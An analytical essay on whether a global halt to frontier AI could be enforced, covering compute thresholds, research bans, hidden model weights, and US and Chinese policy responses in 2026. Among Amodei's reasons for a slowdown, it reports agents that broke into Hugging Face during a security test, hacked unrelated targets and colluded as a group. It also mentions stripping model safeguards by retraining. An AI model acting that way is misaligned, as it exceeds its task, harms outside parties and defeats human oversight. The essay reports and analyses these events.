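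The assumption that progress slows in proportion to research effort may be too optimistic. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and a much smaller group might skip the worst ideas, so progress might fall by less than the number of researchers. If progress depended on the square root of effort, for example, a tenth of the effort would still produce about a third of the progress. The limit would then last 20 years at the slow rate and about 5 at the fast one. The starting figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is also a guess. If 10²⁶ is already enough to train something dangerous, the limit would last only about 4 years at the slow rate and 1 year at the fast one with research unrestricted.

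There are also reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. One is that the fastest estimates measure catch-up, or how quickly developers find cheaper ways to match an existing model. Developers can often do this by training on the outputs of a stronger model. If no one has built a dangerous model before the halt, developers will have none to copy, and progress towards one may be much slower.

Some improvements also work much better at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in very small training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as companies train larger models. Compute for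 the biggest models is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A ban would stop that growth, and an idea that helps at 10²⁷ FLOP might be of little use to someone limited to 10²⁴.

Epoch AI finds this plausible but not conclusive, partly because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to models 100,000 times larger. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and improving data may depend less on large training runs. If so, a research ban that covered only algorithms would miss much of what improves models.

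The authority could lower its limits as methods improved, but then it would have more people to police. At the slow rate, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, and to less than one chip after three, to keep the same margin of safety. Within about four or five years, the limit would reach ordinary home computers. At the fast rate, it would drop below one chip in the first year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

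### Research

A lot of AI research hasn't needed big data centres, which makes a ban on research harder to enforce. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing the inventors had needed. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of 8 H100s, which is half the number that the draft agreement lets people own without registering.

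The most important of them needed far less. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. One H100 could repeat all the training in that paper in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing in total, often because they were cleverer ways to do the same calculation, and their inventors could check them without training a whole model. (Some of these did need many chips for a short time.)

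This probably understates the computing needed to invent a method. Papers leave out most of the experiments that failed, and they include little about how much computing others later used to confirm that an idea works in a large model. Many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones, so someone with eight chips might make a real discovery without being able to tell it from a dozen false ones.

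Research also seems to require more computing over time. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total computation used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will involve around 1,000 H100s, which an authority would have a much better chance of finding. But these trends come from a time when the leading laboratories had plenty of chips, and researchers with only a few would look for ideas they could test on that hardware.

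The authority could watch the researchers instead of the chips. The number of people it would have to watch depends heavily on where it draws the line:

| Group | Rough number of people |
|---|---|
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant chip companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

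Scher thinks a reasonable overall estimate is that tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research. A government could track that many people without watching everyone else, much as it tracks people with security clearances. But the estimate covers only people who have the skills now, and others could learn them during a long halt.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help check compliance with a research ban. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching organisations with the relevant skills, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are familiar and not very intrusive. For example, the American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors since 1978. Others would be rather unpleasant for AI researchers,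 such as software that records what they do on their work computers, phone bans in offices, and lie detector tests, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, with automated code checks for organisations that operate openly. Examining every large training run for unfamiliar methods would be particularly useful. Someone might still secretly invent a better method on eight chips, but they couldn't use it in a big monitored data centre without revealing that they had broken the ban, so the invention would be much less valuable.

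This protection works only if the inventor has no large data centre of their own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of the measures would need a lot of development before anyone could use them. He remains uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify.

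### Weights and AI researchers

When a government gives up a bomb, inspectors can weigh the uranium it hands over and compare the result with the country's production records. They can't account for an AI model's weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and nothing goes missing. Inspectors can watch a company erase every copy it admits to having and still miss one that someone made last month.

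Proving that a model has been erased is harder because training spreads copies across many chips and developers save versions as they go. Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of the whole training run couldn't entirely rule out a hidden copy. The developer is the most obvious suspect, since it has better access to its own machines than any thief. Even an honest promise to erase a dangerous model may not reassure a rival government that knows the model existed.

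A cluster below the sixteen-chip limit could probably run an escaped model. Gomes reports that people can already run compressed versions of many open models on home computers, where no cloud company can see what they are doing. He also cites evidence that people can remove a model's safeguards with very little extra training, far below any limit in the MIRI draft. The cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling, so in a few years hobbyists may be able to run models that only companies can run today. For a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, the cost fell more than 280-fold in two years.

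For most models this is a nuisance, but it becomes a serious problem for a halt if the model can do AI research. Otherwise, the authority could concentrate on a few tens of thousands of people, whose names it could learn and who might talk to a colleague or an inspector. If a capable model did the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of the weights. Running the model could also produce better methods, which would reduce the compute needed to train its successor.

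Scher's guess that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent refers to human effort. Suppose a ban cut human effort to 1 percent, but secret copies of an AI did as much useful research as all the humans who had stopped. On the slow estimate, the 10²⁴ limit would again last about six years instead of 630. This is an extreme case, because the copies would need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves, and might not make much progress without large training runs. Epoch AI leans towards expecting these bottlenecks to be strong, but considers the question open.

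AI models that do research would be easier to control than human scientists in one way, because reading everything a model writes is legally and morally much less troubling than reading a scientist's messages. In monitored data centres, software could look for forbidden research in users' questions and the models' answers. But this monitoring would have to cover nearly every cluster that could run the model, including the small ones that are hardest to find.

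The draft agreement allows people to keep using existing AI systems, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it wasn't obvious those systems could do research that would contribute much to superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the leading companies are openly trying to automate their own research. The later a halt begins, the more likely the authority will have to control how people use existing AI as well as prevent the training of new AI, which would require it to watch many more people.

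### What a world state would change

Many of these difficulties exist because governments don't trust each other. The United States can't easily prove to China that it has no secret AI project in a military base, and would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors search its bases. China has the same problem. The draft therefore gives the two countries separate inspection efforts and limits how often foreigners can demand to visit a suspicious site. A single world authority would have no foreign rival to satisfy and could send its own inspectors into its own bases.

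| Obstacle | Would a world state remove it? |
|---|---|
| Rival governments suspect each other of cheating | Yes |
| Chips and researchers move to countries outside the agreement | Yes |
| Courts and privacy laws restrict searches | Only if it is authoritarian |
| People hide small clusters of chips | No, though it could search for them everywhere |
| People keep secret copies of weights | No |
| Officials steal, take bribes or run projects of their own | No, and this might get worse |
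| Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs | No |

Ending borders would make chips much easier to control. Smugglers would have no country to supply outside the authority's reach, and the authority could put inspectors in every chip factory without negotiating. Researchers also couldn't escape a ban by emigrating.

The power to search without a warrant would mainly help the police find small clusters, since large data centres are easy to find without it. But the police would still have to know which of many millions of buildings to search, and China's long struggle with Bitcoin miners suggests that even a capable surveillance state may leave a lot of machines running. The police would also need tips from people who knew about a project. Scher would encourage these by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, which would be impossible under a world state.

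Police with unlimited search powers could seize any hard drive they found, but they couldn't be sure they had found every copy of a model's weights. Although a world government wouldn't have to prove to foreign rivals that a model was gone, its ruler would still have to trust the officials who said they had deleted it.

Those officials may be the weakest part of the system, because a halt gives some of them access to what everyone else is forbidden to have. Suppose the authority keeps a dangerous model at 20 sites for research or security, and each site has a 1 percent chance each year that someone will steal or sell a copy. If the risks are independent, the chance that no copy escapes in ten years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With only one site it would be about 90 percent. These figures are invented, but the risk rises with the number of sites, so even a very powerful government has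 a good reason to keep as few copies as possible, and preferably to prevent anyone from training such a model.

A world state also couldn't undo most of what had happened before it took power. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could recover. He considers some problems reversible, such as states refusing to allow inspections or enforce the rules, and a world state could solve these. But he thinks the discovery of much cheaper training methods, or the development or release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. If uniting the world under one government took twenty years, that government might have complete control of the chip factories but be too late to prevent these developments.

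## The public record: what governments do about AI and how they answered calls to slow down

The US government already uses some of the controls needed to halt advanced AI. It restricts who can buy advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and presses its allies to do the same. But it does this to keep China behind while American companies go faster. The Chinese government also promotes its own AI industry, and polices chatbots' answers. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies asked for a slowdown, which gave both governments an unusually good opportunity to change course. Neither took it, though they agreed to discuss the dangers and to warn each other of accidents.

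### The United States

In July 2025 the White House released President Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Its more than 90 measures include faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and the removal of federal rules that hold developers back. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the plan, reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the country had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. The plan also includes a few safety measures, such as government tests of frontier models for national security risks and research into how models work internally.

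In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one system, where researchers can train models and AI agents can help run experiments. The mission is not a state programme to build superintelligence, though the comparison makes it sound like one, and private companies still build the frontier models.

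Governments also pay for AI systems. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and the Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a broader category. In January 2025, by comparison, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI and two partner companies as they announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Much of the US government's support for AI takes the form of permits, land and protection from regulation, which cost it very little.

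American policy on chips is less consistent. American pressure keeps the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend the restriction to the older machines that China can still buy, and the Chinese government might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals, as Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* explains. But since December 2025 Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The American government therefore doesn't seem to regard these chips purely as a danger.

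US states have done more than the federal government to restrain AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028. Anthropic supported all three laws (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*), none of which limits how capable a model can be.

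Trump has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules, but not everyone in the American government shares the White House's view. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from his budget bill. In December he signed an order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

### China

The Chinese government said in 2017 that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its current programme, AI Plus, mostly aims to get people to use the technology. In August 2025 the government set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In March 2026 the national legislature adopted a Five-Year Plan that extends the programme across the economy, from factories to public services.

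State money matters more in China, where the leading AI companies are much poorer than their American rivals. The government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI investment fund in January 2025. The latest round of its chip fund, from 2024, is worth 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Officials expect a venture fund for AI and other new technologies to attract 1 trillion yuan over twenty years, though much of that would come from local governments and private investors.

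The Chinese government also polices what AI tells its citizens. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to make it uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer must test a chatbot on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of them. These rules do not cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house, and they do not limit how capable the next model may be.

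In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, openly warned that generative AI threatens the country's "political, institutional and ideological security" because it lets people produce manipulative material cheaply and in bulk. *Защо изкуственият интелект плаши Китай?*, a column about the article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, points out that the government has responded by speeding up AI development, with Chinese chips, Chinese software and its own means of control. Evidently, a ruling party can want more AI even when it sees AI as a threat to its power.

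Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials use for American export controls. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any model in the past year. The government has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which would coordinate development and rules but could not order anyone to stop.

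### Other governments

The European Union has the strictest general law. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess the dangers and report serious incidents. The developer may still train the model, whereas the MIRI draft would ban training at a tenth of that level. The EU also wants to catch up in AI, and in 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for it, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

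The Gulf monarchies offer cheap electricity and quick permits. The United Arab Emirates and American partners are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually supposed to draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice what all of OpenAI's chips drew at the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia founded a state-backed AI company, Humain, in 2025.

Russia and North Korea are far behind in AI but no more reluctant to pursue it. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in 2025 he called for Russian models so that the country wouldn't depend on foreign ones. Kim Jong Un watched tests of AI-guided attack drones in March 2025 and told his officials to make such weapons a priority. These authoritarian governments all have rivals, unlike a world state, but their conduct shows that a government can tightly control its population and readily embrace AI.

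### The talks before September

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI since November 2023, when Xi met President Biden in Woodside, California. Both leaders seemed to want an emergency channel. Six months later, a large American delegation went to Geneva for the first formal talks. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went badly. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

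Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". He also believes they were less convinced than the Americans that AI was about to match people at every intellectual task, and so found the extreme risks less relevant. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that they were so uninterested. He says Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and Chinese companies are behind because they lack computing power.

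Biden and Xi still reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, that people, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested.

Mythos changed that in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave this model only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into computer systems, and officials in both countries were alarmed. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his staff were quietly exploring an emergency channel, and one senior official told reporters that the leaders' meeting was an opportunity to "open up a conversation". The administration had ignored the subject for more than a year, despite years of warnings about future models, and took it up only once there was a working model with obvious military uses.

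The new interest didn't extend to limits on AI. At the time, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, and that most of them saw a winner-take-all race.

### Amodei's proposal

*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a request similar to the employees'.

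In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a fanatical group, hacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

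He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law can forbid rivals from making such agreements.
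3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the simple ones of that time.

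For the third step, Amodei suggested four levels of agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes them as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, safety tests before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Amodei considered a full pause unlikely because each side would find it so hard to check on the other. The speed limit would also be hard to check. The columnist compares it to the American and Soviet missile limits of the 1970s, but points out that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like any other from outside.

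### How much time the American lead could buy

In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. If they slowed by more, he expected Chinese projects to pull ahead and then either lose control of AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. He wanted the United States to widen its lead by blocking chip exports, smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres.

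How much time would this allow? 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Two weeks after the essay, Trump put the American lead at a year to a year and a half. If Chinese developers carry on at their present speed, they catch up after the lead divided by the share of speed that the Americans give up:

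| American lead | Americans stop | Americans go at half speed | Americans go at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |

Slowing down instead of stopping makes the lead last longer but doesn't produce more delay. With a lead of 6.5 months, Americans working at half speed would make 6.5 months' worth of progress in the 13 months before the lead ran out. They would gain 6.5 months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped. To gain Amodei's extra year or two, they would need a lead of a year or two.

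He hoped a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he worried about what swarms of agents might do within 6 to 12 months. If the lower estimate of the lead is right, his plan would run out of time just as it was supposed to start working, unless China also slowed down.

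This calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Chinese companies keep up partly by distilling American models, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which suggests the American lead would be wider without distillation.

Trying to widen the lead could also backfire. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, cites a 2025 report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before that happened. He also asks what counts as a lead. China could, for example, be behind in models but ahead in the factories that turn them into drones.

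### The replies of 13 and 14 September

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei on the same day. Altman said OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported Amodei, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, dismissed the risks as exaggerated.

Trump answered the next day from Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He said the country could have guardrails, but that "negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen. On 14 September he wrote on his social media site that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

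He gave other reasons that day, saying that the idea that AI would destroy humanity was a "HOAX", that the government already had enormous power over AI companies, and that AI and data centres could become a bigger source of growth than oil. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* quotes a post in which he wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

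Only some of these reasons depend on China. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to stop even if China does.

His allies mostly repeated the point about China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, though he also wanted to meet industry leaders about safeguards. Sacks made the better argument that if the companies' unreleased models were really that frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they wanted protection from lawsuits over cyberattacks, or rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

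Sacks is right that nothing stopped any one company from slowing down. But agreeing to slow down together might have broken competition law, so Amodei had asked for a waiver.

China's foreign ministry also answered on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and that all countries should promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times was blunter. NDTV Profit reports that it called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes it accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

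The Chinese government was responding to an American executive who wanted to slow the race while widening the American lead through more export controls on China. Guo didn't claim that AI was safe, or say that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did the same, which nobody had offered. A Chinese official could agree with the executive about the danger and still reject those terms. The reply is therefore good evidence that China wouldn't endorse this plan, but rather weak evidence about how it would respond to an equal one.

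### The September summit

Xi arrived in Washington nine days later for a state visit. Officials had worked toward an agreement on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on an incident channel in his talks with the Chinese the weekend before. Bessent did not advocate slowing down, and had said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of results, places these agreements seventh. The White House announced that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese list uses "AI".

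Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested examples, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each country would first need a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. Without one, a government might not know it had anything to report over the hotline.

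A good communication channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is valuable between nuclear powers, but it wouldn't prevent the accident.

Trump made clear that he had agreed to nothing more. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to share technology with China while he was ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi had said during the visit that AI should remain under human control and benefit people, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026). Xi's statement was more cautious than anything Trump said, but it didn't commit China to slow down either.

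Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, added that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. So the White House objected to international AI rules in general, not only to those that would slow its own companies.

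On 29 September, three days after the summit results came out, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it created no legal duties.

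The accord partly achieves Amodei's first step, since the companies accepted outside scrutiny, but it does not include his second, a limit on the pace of progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, so each company could pick an evaluator it liked. The accord still went further than Trump's position two weeks earlier, when he said that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

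### November

Trump still rejected international control on 19 November, when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders at their summit in Shenzhen, China. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and wouldn't let it happen. But he now acknowledged some danger, after calling the worst fears a hoax in September. He described the technology as "almost completely good" and said governments had to be "very careful" in managing its bad elements, as Anews quotes him.

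He and Xi apparently also agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC this, but VOA reports that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks.

If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, warned that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on the software's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

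By the end of the month, the two governments had answered the main requests for restraint as follows:

| Request | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier development | Refused | Dismissed the call as fear-mongering |
| Binding national safety rules | No federal law, but a voluntary accord and some state laws | Already has binding rules, mostly on public services and their content |
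| An international body for AI | Opposes international governance | Has proposed one, without power to stop development |
| Regular talks about risks | Agreed | Agreed |
| Warnings about dangerous incidents | Agreed, without defining an incident | Agreed, without defining an incident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent; no written text |

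Everything the two countries agreed to leaves both free to build more capable AI, and neither would lose much if the other cheated. The 2024 nuclear agreement also required little of either government, because neither was planning to let a computer launch its missiles.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the current relationship would allow. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. He still thought the dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. He may be right, but the first Geneva talks show that the two sides can meet and still discuss different problems.

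### Congress and the companies after the refusal

Some members of Congress wanted much more than Amodei did. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill before his essay and introduced it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison, and the government would have to seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere. These details come from *The Ming Mistake*, a newsletter by thelasikdoc, an eye surgeon who opposes the bill and compares it to the end of Zheng He's voyages.

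By his account, the ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks. Sanders describes superintelligence as AI that is smarter than any human and can act beyond human control, but the ban's threshold is surprisingly low, and models already on sale could arguably meet it. A court might have to decide whether the law banned those models or only more dangerous future ones.

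The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, though opposition to AI doesn't follow party lines exactly. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican congressman Chip Roy appeared on stage with Sanders in September. Sanders had already introduced a bill in March to stop the construction of AI data centres, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version.

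Among other Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, wanted immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on AI that improves itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, had said that AI needs rules but that slowing it down was an "impossible endeavor". In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027.

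On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it has great benefits. He also believed people could build it safely. But he now wanted a law to enforce the slowdown he had asked for in September. Under this law, the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had advanced faster than the safety measures. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

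Casar replied the same evening that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) also reports that AI safety experts said Amodei's rules would not stop the most dangerous advances.

Anthropic partly followed Sacks's advice to slow down without permission. It moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, a much shorter period than Amodei wanted the law to require, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of 80,000 Hours's estimate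 of the American lead over China. OpenAI and Google, which are much closer behind Anthropic than China is, had not promised to wait.

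## Evidence on motives: why governments promote AI

Politicians' explanations are poor evidence about why governments promote AI because they tend to give several reasons at once. In September 2026, for example, President Trump's reasons for refusing a slowdown included competition with China, economic growth and his view that the danger was a hoax. A world state would remove only the competition, so it matters whether he would still promote AI without a rival.

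Five explanations are common, and they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind a rival | Governments that could win or lose the race promote AI hardest | States with no chance of leading promote it too |
| Growth and tax revenue | Governments promote data centres and everyday use as much as the best models | They give up profitable business to keep AI from a rival |
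| Control of the population | Police buy AI after unrest, especially in authoritarian states | Democracies promote AI just as hard |
| Influence of AI companies and investors | Policy follows the industry's wishes even when voters disagree | Governments refuse what the leading companies ask for |
| Disbelief that AI could be catastrophic, or confidence that people can manage it | Policy changes when officials see convincing evidence of danger | Officials who accept the danger carry on anyway |

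More than one can be true, and the mix probably differs from one government to another.

### Police purchases and unrest in China

Economists have measured the motive of control more carefully than the others. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied what Chinese police do after local unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. One of these contracts, signed by a police department in Heilongjiang Province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

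When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest. But a booming city might have had both more protests and a richer police force. The economists therefore repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has no obvious effect on a police budget. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

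It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most of it. So Beraja and colleagues studied unrest during weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. The statistical evidence is weaker for this finding than for the one about purchases. Two of the four estimates for facial recognition alone are not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

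*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, found a similar pattern in different data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone suppressed protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved nearby. The evidence is correlational, but it makes the earlier result more believable.

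Repression also helped the AI industry. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

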